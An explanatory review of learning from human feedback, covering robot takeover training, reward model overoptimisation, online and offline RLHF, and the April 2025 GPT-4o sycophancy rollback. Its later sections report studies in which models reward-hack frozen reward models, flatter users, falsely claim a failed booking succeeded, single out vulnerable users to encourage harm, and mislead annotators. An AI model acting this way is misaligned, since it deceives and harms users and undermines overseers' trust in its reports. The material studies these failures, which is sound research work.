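Christiano and colleagues trained agents on people's comparisons of short clips. They also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, but the reward model then captured only part of what mattered. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same rally repeated endlessly. This was probably because clips from early in training show many missed balls and hardly any winning shots.

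In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested reward models that had received feedback throughout training. Their agents learned nine Atari games without seeing the score. The agents started from demonstrations and then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them at the start and the rest at a falling rate during training. The researchers then froze the reward models from their most successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch.

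Training new agents on a finished reward model didn't significantly improve performance in any of the nine games, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye the new agents did much worse. They found behaviour that earned more and more reward from the model while their real game scores collapsed. Agents trained while an annotator kept comparing clips sometimes had similar drops, but these were temporary, because the annotator could mark down bad behaviour once it appeared in the clips.

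This is evidence against correcting a system early and then stopping. The frozen reward models had learned from every comparison in a successful run, but a new agent can try things that the old one never did. For example, if an owner trains one robot to clear the counter and copies its reward model into another, the second robot may cover the dirty plates with a tea towel instead of removing them.

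In most of these runs, a program compared clips of the agent's play using the game score. Feedback from people gave clearly worse results than the program's in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The annotators favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, which taught it to repeat pointless movements. Live feedback can therefore create the entrenched behaviour it is supposed to prevent.

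Robots can also exploit an incomplete measure of success. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to press a bell, using a classifier to detect success. Without information about human preferences, the arm often moved sideways near the button, which risks tipping the bell over. Operators took over to bring the arm in from above, and training on these corrections produced a safer approach.

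### Networks that overfit their first experience

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin and colleagues gave the clearest evidence that early training can do lasting damage. They let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 steps of experience and updated its network 100,000 times on those steps before normal training resumed. After almost a million more steps, the robot still couldn't do the task.

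In another test, an agent that had trained too intensively on its data failed, but a fresh network learned quickly from the same data, so the first agent's later experience wasn't necessarily the problem. Nikishin and colleagues therefore periodically reset part or all of the network and kept the stored experience, which improved results.

These experiments, run without human participants, show that a network can lose its ability to learn from later experience, which would make later corrections less effective too. But the remedy was a reset, which takes no extra time from people. A network could also overfit to early corrections if it trains too hard on an owner's first clumsy attempts to help.

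Takeover training may be prone to this problem because it reuses scarce robot data many times. Mo and colleagues describe a high ratio of updates to data as part of the standard method. Testing whether resets make late takeovers more effective would show how much the bias affects this kind of training.

### Why the form of correction matters

A simple calculation shows another way for a habit to harden. Suppose the robot puts a wet pan in the cupboard with probability $p$ and on the rack otherwise. It learns by a rule like that of COACH, in which praise makes an action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. Let $L$ be the log-odds of the cupboard, and let each update have a step size of 1. Then

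$$\Delta L=-(1-p)\ \text{ after criticism of the cupboard},\qquad \Delta L=-p\ \text{ after a demonstration of the rack}$$

The table shows how many corrections of each kind the robot needs before it prefers the rack.

| How often it uses the cupboard | Criticisms | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 11 | 3 |
| 99% | about 105 | 6 |

Once the robot uses the cupboard 99% of the time, criticism hardly changes its policy. Praising the robot for using the rack is also slow, because it does so with only one pan in every hundred. A person can correct it much faster by taking over and putting the pan on the rack.

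By this calculation, the habit hardens about 26-fold if the owner only criticises and threefold if the owner takes over. Other algorithms would give different figures. TAMER, for example, adjusts its predicted rating in proportion to the error, so criticism can change a confident prediction quickly. Whether a habit hardens may therefore depend as much on how people correct it as on how long they wait.

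### How robots learn from takeovers

The best-known method for learning from takeovers is HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The robot starts with some demonstrations, then practises on real objects and earns a reward only when it succeeds. An operator watches and can take over at any moment with a hand-held controller. Luo and colleagues reported near-perfect success rates on tasks such as assembling electronics after one to two and a half hours of training.

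The system stores every step in a replay buffer and copies the steps under human control into a second buffer, which also holds the demonstrations. Each training batch takes half its steps from each buffer. If the operator controls 1,000 of 20,000 steps, and the initial demonstrations are left out of the calculation, then 5% of the steps supply more than half of the training data. The network trains on each of them about 21 times as often as on each of the robot's own steps.

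An early takeover stays in the buffer and influences the rest of training, so it has longer to take effect than a late one. Any mistakes the operator made during the takeover also stay in the buffer.

Several groups have since used HIL-SERL as a baseline. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), HIL-SERL reached 100% success on six tasks, including inserting a plug and opening a drawer. Its average success rate was lower in *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) and in *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers.

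| Study | Tasks | Success of HIL-SERL | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 6 | 100% on each, after 6 to 70 minutes | Not compared |
| Deng and colleagues | 5 | 81% on average | 34% |
| Lin and colleagues | 5 | 84% on average | 54% |
| Mo and colleagues | 3 | 98%, 36% and 16% | Fell during training, depending on the task |

Much of the spread comes from differences between the tasks. Mo and colleagues' hardest task was moving a sandbag that changed shape in the gripper, whereas Liu and colleagues started every attempt with the objects in the same places. Operators and experimental details probably matter too. When the same model of arm was used to wipe a whiteboard, people controlled 31% of the steps in Deng and colleagues' experiment and 63% in Lin and colleagues', but the robot reached 85% success in both.

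### Some help compared with none

Liu and colleagues compared SERL, the earlier method without takeovers, with their own automated version of takeovers. After eight minutes of practice at inserting a plug, SERL succeeded in none of 50 attempts and HIL-SERL succeeded in all 50. The results were the same on the drawer after 45 minutes.

These results show that help matters, but not that bad behaviour hardens without it. A robot rewarded only for inserting the plug may never succeed by chance, and then it has nothing to learn from. Help at the start gives it its first successes. A robot without that early help might learn just as quickly if someone started helping an hour later.

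Some failures in these experiments look more like bad habits. Liu and colleagues studied when operators using HIL-SERL had to step in. Sometimes the robot's movements had shrunk until the arm hovered around one spot, and sometimes the robot kept moving away from the target because it had overestimated the value of doing so. Both problems could plausibly get worse with training. To find out whether they harden, the researchers would have had to leave some robots uncorrected for longer and count how often operators then had to take over.

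### Varying when help stops

Liu and colleagues' method, AutoSERL, tests timing more directly, though the help comes from a program. The program compares the gripper's position with a short stretch of one recorded demonstration, and this stretch moves forward as the attempt goes on. If the gripper is more than two centimetres away, the program guides it back towards the recorded path, unless that would mean going backwards. If the gripper gets stuck near the object, the program moves it to a safe point and replays the next part of the recording.

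The program switches off permanently after the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions. On the drawer task, Liu and colleagues also tried a limit of 50, which ends the help sooner, and a version in which the help never ended. The limit of ten worked best. Without a limit, success peaked after about 19,500 steps and then fell. Liu and colleagues suggest that the robot had come to rely on the help, or that the program wrongly classified the robot as stuck when it was making small movements.

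The experiment supports giving help at the start and then withdrawing it, at least on one task, and shows that correction can go on for too long. But every version had help from the beginning, so the experiment can't show whether the same help would have worked less well if it had started later.

In Lin and colleagues' system, a scheduler learns during training when to let the robot's own policy act, when to guide it back towards a demonstration, and when to use a controller that follows a plan for the task. When the robot was learning to move a ring, its own policy had control 36% of the time at first and 91% by the end, while its success rate without help rose from 0% to 88%.

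Lin and colleagues compared this with a scheduler that chose between the three at fixed odds throughout.

| Scheduler | Moving the ring | Folding a towel |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed odds | 75% | 80% |
| Learned | 88% | 85% |

The learned scheduler also adapted to what was happening within each attempt, so the improvement can't all be due to timing. Human takeovers came mainly early in training, when the robot most often got into dangerous positions, so their frequency doesn't show that early takeovers taught it more.

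### Correcting a robot after it has learned from recordings

Several experiments from 2026 fixed robots that had already finished learning from recordings, which should have been difficult if bad behaviour hardened quickly. Some of the experiments used a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements.

*ROVE* (2026) reports on a humanoid robot that had learned from demonstrations to erase a whiteboard and put bread in a toaster. The researchers let it attempt the tasks, took over when it was about to fail, and retrained it on the resulting data. Over three rounds, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 57% to 87% on the toaster task. Each round used a similar amount of new data, and the robot was still improving in the last round.

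*BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) froze a trained model and taught a small second policy to adjust its movements. The original model never managed to hang a packet of snacks by the hole in its wrapper, but with the adjustments it succeeded 85% of the time. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) used a similar arrangement for inserting pegs and routing cables. The robot first learned from 20 demonstrations. After ten more minutes of training with takeovers, it did better on every task than HIL-SERL, and better than a robot that had 100 demonstrations and adjusted its movements without human help.

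A robot can therefore learn from recordings first and let people fix what is left. This is a serious objection to the claim that people must step in early. But none of these comparisons included a robot that received the same number of corrections while it was still learning from recordings, so earlier help might have taken less effort. Most of the failures also look like missing skills, which may be easier to fix than a well-practised bad habit.

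Freezing the old network may also avoid the problem of hardening. If the old policy still directs the owner's robot to the cupboard and a second policy redirects its arm to the rack, the old habit remains. *ROVE* retrained the main policy, so it is better evidence on this point.

### When people correct badly

People who argue for early takeovers usually assume that supervisors take over at the right moment and do the right thing. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested both assumptions in *Q-OIL*, where eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, for 24 training runs. When people took over, the action the robot was about to take was hardly worse than at other times, but the robot's progress had levelled off or reversed over the preceding steps.

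"Early" therefore has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A person can take over in the first minute of training and still be late within that attempt, because the mistake that caused the trouble came several steps before. Iavorskaia and colleagues deal with this by subtracting a penalty from the reward for the steps leading up to a takeover:

$$\tilde r_{t-i}=r_{t-i}-\lambda\rho^{\,i}$$

Here $t$ is the last step before the takeover, $i$ counts backwards from it, $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty and $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. If $\rho=0.5$, the last step gets the full penalty, the one before gets half, and the one before that gets a quarter. This spreads the penalty over several steps, including some that did not cause the takeover.

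Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that the corrections were worse than people's own demonstrations. The fully trained robot would usually have acted differently in the same situations, partly because people used other strategies, such as grasping an object from the other side. Copying every correction would teach the robot to mix incompatible strategies.

The problem is more serious with a humanoid robot. In *ROVE*, an operator wearing a headset had to match their body to the robot's position before taking control, and even skilled operators hesitated or pulled the robot's hand back at first. HG-DAgger, which copied all of these movements, did worse on both tasks than the policy trained only on demonstrations, and it often hesitated in the same way.

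Zhao and colleagues report another case in which takeovers did harm. A trained model successfully plugged in a phone charger 90% of the time. After further training with RLT, an existing method that uses human takeovers, its success rate fell to 58%. RLT eventually reached 97%, but needed about three times as much data. When a person took over, RLT recorded the person's correction in place of the model's suggested movement. The second policy, which receives the model's suggestions, was therefore trained on suggestions it would never get when running without a person.

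A correction can even reward the mistake that led to it. Teegavarapu and colleagues give the robot a bonus for the steps under human control, so that it explores what people showed it. If the algorithm passed this bonus back to earlier steps in the usual way, getting stuck would gain value because a rescue follows. To prevent this, they keep two value estimates, one with the bonus and one without, and use only the one without it to value the state a step leads to. The bonus also has less effect as takeovers become rarer.

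Supporters of takeovers can reply that these problems come from how systems use corrections, and that better methods have largely fixed them. *ROVE* marks when the operator stops hesitating and trains the robot to favour the more valuable parts of a takeover. Zhao and colleagues measure how consistent people are in each direction of movement. If people always hold a packet at the same height but approach the hook from different sides, the robot stays close to their height and has more freedom in its approach. This method reached 100% on the phone charger, compared with 58% for RLT with the same amount of data.

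Mo and colleagues compare each human action $a_H$ with what the robot would do now, $a_\pi$, and set the target weight of the correction to

$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(Q(s,a_H)-Q(s,a_\pi))\big)}$$

If the robot's own action is now worth 2 more than the person's, the correction gets a weight of only 12%, so an early correction can help at first without holding the robot back later. The evidence for this feature is modest, because a version that aimed for a constant weight of 50% also succeeded every time on the bell task and was only slower.

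Their method's performance also dropped less when human help was vaguer. On the sandbag task, operators either steered the robot towards the goal or only moved it away from danger. With the vaguer help, their method's success rate fell from 68% to 52%, while that of a rival method that relied more on imitation fell from 66% to 30%. This experiment varied where people steered the robot, but did not test when they should steer it.

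### What a person's time costs

Liu and colleagues argue that operators get tired, respond at different speeds and cost money. Figures from Iavorskaia and colleagues allow a rough comparison of the time needed for supervised training and for recording demonstrations. Collecting 100 demonstrations took them about 30 minutes for the peg, 45 for a lid that had to be inserted edge by edge, and 60 for the cable. The table assumes that 20 demonstrations take a fifth as long and that someone then watches the whole training session. The totals are within 20% of each other except on the hard version of the peg task, where supervised training takes 70% longer.

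| Task | 100 demonstrations | 20 demonstrations and supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| Peg, easy version | 30 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Peg, hard version | 30 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Lid | 45 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Cable | 60 minutes | 57 minutes |

Robots trained with human takeovers outperformed those that only copied 100 demonstrations, so the time people spent intervening was worthwhile. But correction didn't clearly take less human effort, and a system that needs someone to watch it can't be left to train overnight.

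AutoSERL removes the operator's takeovers. With one demonstration, it reached 100% success on all six of Liu and colleagues' tasks. It took less time than HIL-SERL on three tasks, the same on two and slightly more on one. People still had to judge whether each attempt succeeded. The result suggests that much of an operator's work in simple tasks is bringing the arm back to a sensible path, which needs no human judgement.

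It worked less well in Lin and colleagues' tests, where its average success was 74% and people had to control 14% of the steps. In one attempt, the gripper closed without picking up the ring. AutoSERL brought the arm back to the recorded path, and the robot moved to the destination without the ring. A person would have opened the gripper and tried again.

Deng and colleagues trained a model to notice the kind of stall that makes people step in. Let $V_t$ be the estimated progress towards success, from 0 to 1, and let $\Delta V$ be its change at each step. The model estimates a risk

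$$R_t=(1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma_r^{\,i}\,(\epsilon-\Delta V_{t-i})$$

where $\epsilon$ is the progress expected per step, $K$ is the number of recent steps and $\gamma_r$ gives older ones less weight. If the risk stays high, the system finds a similar failure in its memory and steers towards a good position that followed it. Human control fell from 34% of the steps to 15%, and average success rose from 81% to 88%. The gain in success is seven attempts out of 100, which could be chance, but the saving in human effort is large.

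Lin and colleagues' later system cut human control to 0.8%, with a 90% success rate. In an hour of training, people would control the robot for about 28 seconds, compared with 32 minutes for HIL-SERL. Programs or people still controlled 56% of the robot's steps.

Both systems still depend on earlier human work. Deng and colleagues' recovery policy learned from past interventions. Lin and colleagues' programmed controller contained a plan for each task, and without it, success fell to zero on both tasks where they tested this. People also had to stay available for dangerous or unusual failures. These results weaken the case for having a person correct every stall. They provide less evidence about whether the robot needs early correction, since the programs supplied much of it.

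They also leave out disagreements about what the robot should do. Everyone agrees that the plug should be in the socket. A program can detect that the gripper is stuck, but someone has to tell it that the owner hates having pans on the counter.

### A test of early against late correction

To find out whether bad behaviour hardens, researchers could train many copies of a robot that reliably develops the same flaw, such as hitting the bell from the side. People would start correcting some copies early in training, some halfway through and some at the end. Let $C(t)$ be the number of corrections needed to make the flaw rare when correction starts at time $t$. The behaviour has hardened if $C(t)$ rises as $t$ increases.

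Several extra groups would help explain the result:

- Some people would only criticise, while others would take over.
- Some late-corrected robots would have their networks reset first but keep their stored experience.
- Some would keep the old policy frozen and learn adjustments on top of it.
- After the flaw became rare, half the robots in every group would go on training without people, to see whether it returned.

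If late correction takes more work and a reset removes the difference, overfitting to early experience is probably responsible. If only the people who criticise need more corrections, the form of feedback matters more than the delay. If $C(t)$ stays flat but the flaw returns after people leave, the robot needs continued correction, and starting early won't be enough.

A separate comparison would give every robot one hour of a person's attention, at different points in training, and judge them all after the same total amount of practice. A better robot makes fewer mistakes, so a person supervising late in training may spend most of the hour waiting for one. Counting only corrections would leave out that waiting time.

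Researchers could run most of this in simulation if the simulated people step in when progress stalls. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that six learning methods ranked in the same order with simulated people of this kind as with real participants. Researchers would still have to check the result in a smaller trial with real people, using different operators for each group, because someone who has corrected the same robot for hours is more practised and more tired.

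## What fresh feedback and user behaviour do to language models

Chatbot developers, much like the owner of a kitchen robot, can either have people judge what the model writes as it trains or train it on judgements and conversations they already have. Experiments on language models can be far larger than those on robots, with hundreds of thousands of comparisons, but most of the controlled experiments use simulated people.

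### From comparisons to a chatbot

Developers usually start with a model that can already write reasonable answers. As with the video clips, people pick the better of two answers to a prompt, and the developers fit a reward model to their choices. The language model, which is now the policy, then trains on the reward model's scores. For prompt $x$ and answer $y$, training typically maximises

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

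where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_0$ is the policy at the start. The second term penalises drift. At $\beta=0.1$, an answer that has become 100 times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.46 points.

The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those people compared. Suppose a user asks for comments on a cover letter. In the early comparisons, people preferred friendly comments to curt ones, so the reward model scores friendliness highly. Later in training, the language model starts calling every letter outstanding, and the reward model scores this highly too, although nobody has compared answers like that. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), training against a fixed reward model almost always raises the score it gives, but people's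 real preference for the answers rises for a while and then often falls. Atari agents trained on frozen reward models failed in the same way.

A model learns with human participation if the developers show people the gushing comments, because people can then mark them down. If the developers collected every comparison before training, the model's learning is closer to learning from behaviour, as with the clips that the robot's owner judged one Sunday. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most existing systems work this way.

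The word "online" can be misleading here, because researchers use it for two different things.

| Set-up | Who writes the training answers | When people judge |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | An earlier model | Before training |
| Online, with fresh answers | The current model | Before training, after which a reward model takes over |
| Online, with fresh judgements | The current model | During training |

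People take part in the training only when they give fresh judgements.

### Fresh answers with old judgements

Many developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, most often with a method called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). If people chose answer $y_c$ over answer $y_r$, DPO increases the margin

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r\mid x)}$$

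Training can produce a margin of $\ln 4$ by making the chosen answer twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, or by making the chosen answer half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. In the second case, both answers lose probability to others that nobody has judged.

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) also found, using a closely related method, that the chosen answers became less likely during training, most of all when training was offline. The experiments covered four sets of comparisons, including summaries and chatbot conversations. A large model trained on human comparisons labelled all the data and judged the results in place of people.

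The offline and online versions used the same loss and started from the same labelled comparisons. The online version's only other labels came from a reward model fitted to those comparisons, so it received no new human information. For the same amount of drift, the online version still generally did better, and its best results were higher on all four datasets.

Tang and colleagues tested whether the online version did better because it saw a wider range of answers. They saved every answer from an online run, with its label, and gave them all to the offline method in random order. This hardly helped on most tasks, although the offline method came close to the online one on chatbot conversations. Training on answers from the best finished policy didn't help much either. Offline training worked best when at least some of the answers resembled what the model wrote at the start.

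Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how fresh the answers a model trains on need to be. They used two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. One copy wrote answers and the other trained on them, and the researchers varied how often they updated the first copy to match the second. Accuracy on maths problems, where a program checked the answers, was as follows.

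| When the writer matched the trainee | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47% | 34% | 24% |
| Only at the start (offline) | 54% | 36% | 29% |
| Every 100 steps | 59% | 39% | 35% |
| Every 10 steps | 57% | 39% | 31% |
| Every step | 59% | 40% | 33% |

A delay of 100 steps did no measurable harm. For open-ended requests, an existing reward model scored the answers. Online training raised the win rate on one standard test by 57% relative to offline DPO. Updating the answer-generating model every five or ten steps worked about as well as updating it every step. But the reward model gave long answers higher scores, and the answers grew longer during training. Training on fresh answers can't correct this kind of bias while the reward model stays the same.

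The advantage of fresh answers may also shrink as models grow. In *Aletheia* (2026), which trained models to check computer code, online training beat offline training by 23 points with a model of 1.5 billion parameters and by 7 points with one of 14 billion. According to *Humanline* (2025), online methods for training on preferences can reach better results, but they take more computing and time and are less stable.

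### Fresh judgements

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of using up to 200,000 judgements to train a nine-billion-parameter model. A simulator, built from a much larger model trained on real human feedback, made the judgements.

- The offline version collected all its comparisons on the starting model and then trained.
- The periodic version retrained from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons and used the new model to write the next batch of answers.
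- The online version updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons.
- The last version did the same, but also chose which answers to compare.

All three versions with fresh judgements did much better than the offline one. The version that chose its comparisons needed fewer than 20,000 to match the result the offline version got with 200,000. The paper also projects that a million well-chosen judgements would match a billion offline ones, but this extrapolates far beyond the data.

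In earlier online methods, frequent updates caused performance to collapse after it had improved for a while. The training signal for an answer in those methods was $p-\tfrac12$, where $p$ is the predicted chance that the answer beats the alternative. When Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant to every signal, the collapse no longer happened.

The simulator that supplied the judgements also scored the final test. If it overrated flattering comments on cover letters, a model that learned to flatter would have appeared to improve. The experiment therefore shows that fresh judgements help a model score well with the simulator using less data, but not whether a higher score means better responses.

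Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied whether fresh judgements remove flaws from earlier rounds. They trained small language models for four rounds. In each round, a simulated labeller compared pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts. They then fitted a new reward model and trained the policy on it.

In the first round, policies that drifted far from their starting point ended up with true scores (those from the simulated labeller) below zero. By the fourth round, policies that started afresh each time stayed above zero even after drifting far. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Reward models trained on comparisons from every round did better than those trained only on the latest. That makes sense for a labeller whose preferences never change,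 but with real people the old comparisons could add to the lag.

The most important result for hardening is that policies improved every round when each round started from the original model. Under the same rule for reusing comparisons, policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in round two and didn't recover. Their average true score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Blending the old policy with its starting point helped on average but didn't rescue the worst runs.

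The flaw persisted even though new feedback arrived every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's answers becoming less varied, and a small calculation shows why that would matter. If a model gives gushing comments with probability $q$ and honest ones otherwise, a pair of its answers contains one of each with probability $2q(1-q)$.

| How often the model gushes | Useful pairs in 1,000 comparisons |
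|---|---|
| 50% | 500 |
| 75% | 375 |
| 90% | 180 |
| 99% | 20 |

When both comments gush, the person can't pick one that doesn't. If 99% of comments gush, the developers would need almost 19 times as many comparisons as they would at 75% to get the same number of useful ones, in which only one comment gushes.

Resets also helped the networks that had overfitted their early experience, though a reset discards whatever else the policy had learned. The experiment does not directly test hardening, because every policy received its first fresh comparisons at the same point. The models were also tiny by current standards, and larger reward models made it easier for the blended policies to improve.

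### Training on what users do

Comparisons cost money, while users of a released chatbot produce evidence for free. But most of what these users do has at least two plausible interpretations. The interpretations below are examples.

| What the user does | Reading if the answer was good | Reading if the answer was bad |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts it | It solved the problem | They couldn't see the mistake |
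| Edits it | They added a personal touch | They fixed an error |
| Rephrases the question | They want to take the idea further | The answer missed the point |
| Leaves | They have what they need | They gave up |

An edit is the most informative of these, because it includes the text the user wanted. The others leave the developers to guess.

Developers have responded by being selective about which signals they train on. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on the heart emojis that users attach to answers. Hearts are rare, but the developers considered them plentiful enough at scale, easy to interpret and correlated with long-term satisfaction. According to the paper, developers often choose a signal by intuition at first and check the choice later by looking at the models it produces.

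*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot already in use. Its developers trained separate models to predict different user reactions, such as emojis and requests for a new answer. They kept only the two most reliable models, which predicted whether the user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up, and used them to help select which generated answers to train on. They write that using such signals directly as rewards remains an open research question.

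Continuing a conversation is a kind of engagement, so it has the same weakness as session length in a social media app. A chatbot could keep people talking by giving half an answer at a time.

Better evidence may come from what users write next. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used two large collections of real conversations to test whether a model learns more when it is trained on the content of a user's reaction, such as a request for clarification, and not only on whether the reaction was positive or negative. The content helped on a test of short questions but not on a test of longer, more complex ones, where people presumably most need a better assistant.

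All these signals also affect the model only when it is next updated. In its reports on the case below, OpenAI said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in just under a year, or about one every ten weeks.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model turned out to be *sycophantic*, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

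The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory about each user. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI had found this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

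Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest comment on a cover letter scores 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.08. Any two changes leave the honest comment ahead by 0.04, but all three put the flattering one ahead by 0.04, and training then makes flattery more and more likely.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, although nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the tests a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI chose to release the update because of the users' response rather than hold it back because of a few experts' impressions, and later called this the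 wrong decision.

The users' approval was weak evidence that the update was safe, because the model had been trained partly on similar approval. A model that has learned to please people in the moment will also do well in a trial that measures whether it does so. The expert testers were useful because they judged something other than the model's immediate appeal.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter report it published first, OpenAI attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI also said that it would add tests for sycophancy, let problems with a model's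 behaviour block a release, and pay more attention to hands-on testing.

Users participated on an enormous scale and found the flaw within days. However, OpenAI fixed it by returning to an older model, much as Wolf and colleagues reset their policies. Nobody outside the company knows how much more training the new model would have needed to become honest. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal, so we also don't know how much that signal contributed.

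### Models that learn to manipulate their raters

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already shown in simulation that training on user ratings could have worse effects than this. The researchers started with a version of Llama 3 that had been through safety training and had it talk to simulated users, who rated its answers positively or negatively. They trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the new version. The ratings always concerned the current model, so the lag was as short as the method allowed.

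In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see. They tended to rate the model badly if it mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea anyway. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated it well if it encouraged them, which it learned to do. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme in later ones.

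Fresh feedback caused this because each round rewarded the most pleasing answers, and the next round started from a model that gave more of them.

The first version of the therapy experiment assumed, implausibly, that every user rewards encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated it with a mixture of users. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

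This is hard to notice in averages across users. Suppose the 2% of users who are vulnerable rate encouragement at +1 and sensible advice at −1, while the other 98% do the reverse.

| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | −0.96 |
| Advises everyone sensibly | 0.96 |
| Encourages only the vulnerable | 1.00 |

A model that encourages only the vulnerable users raises the average by 0.04, so it would look slightly better in a trial even though it harms one user in fifty.

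Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

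These experiments show what training can produce when some people reward bad answers, but not how many real users do so. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, and they concede that one of their four settings, in which users ask for advice about trying something harmful for the first time, was unrealistic. The closest real case is the withdrawn GPT-4o update. It confirms that ratings from ordinary users can push a model towards agreeing with them, but OpenAI's reports don't describe anything like the targeting of vulnerable people.

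### Better questions and better-informed raters

People who favour participation can reply that developers who ask for a thumbs-up are asking a poor question, often of people who can't know the answer. On this view, the failures come from low-effort feedback, and developers should ask better questions or ask people who know more.

There is good evidence that choosing questions carefully saves effort. In the most efficient version tested by Asghari and colleagues, the model wrote sixteen answers to each prompt. A hundred small networks predicted which of any two answers the judge would prefer, and the system asked the judge about the pair on which their predictions varied most. For a prompt about whether a sentence was positive or negative, it asked about "positive" and "Neutral." rather than "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

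This could also help correct an entrenched flaw. If a model gushes about cover letters 99% of the time, two random comments include an honest one only 2% of the time, but a set of sixteen includes at least one 15% of the time. The system will still choose the honest comment for a comparison only if the networks are unsure about it. If they all confidently predict that people prefer gushing, the system will choose other comments to compare.

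Asking people for more detailed feedback seems to help less than one might expect. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey not yet peer-reviewed, analysed a dataset in which annotators had compared answers, scored them and commented on them. The comparisons already contained most of the information needed to recover the annotators' overall preference, and the scores and comments added little. Comments were more useful for identifying what was wrong with an answer. But the analysis used the annotators' preference as its target, so it couldn't detect a fault in that preference, such as a shared fondness for praise.

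Better-informed raters would plausibly help, but the evidence is thinner. OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem that its trial users missed. However, Williams and colleagues cite work from the same year by Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead hired annotators about facts and computer code. Raters therefore need to be able to check the answers, even when they are paid to judge carefully.

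*Learning through Discernment* (2026), which studies a small model that learns from its users, accordingly recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. It also advises ignoring unclear reactions and mixing in verified outcomes. Lanchantin and colleagues provide some support for mixing. They trained the same model on open-ended requests scored by a reward model, on maths problems checked by a program, or on both.

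| Training | Maths accuracy (Math500) | Score on open-ended requests (ArenaHard) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 28 |
| Open-ended requests only | 35% | 50 |
| Maths only | 59% | 35 |
| Both | 57% | 57 |

Training on the reward model alone made the model worse at maths. Adding problems with checkable answers prevented this, and the model also did better on open-ended requests. This gives some reason to hope that verified results can counterbalance approval, although the experiment didn't measure flattery.

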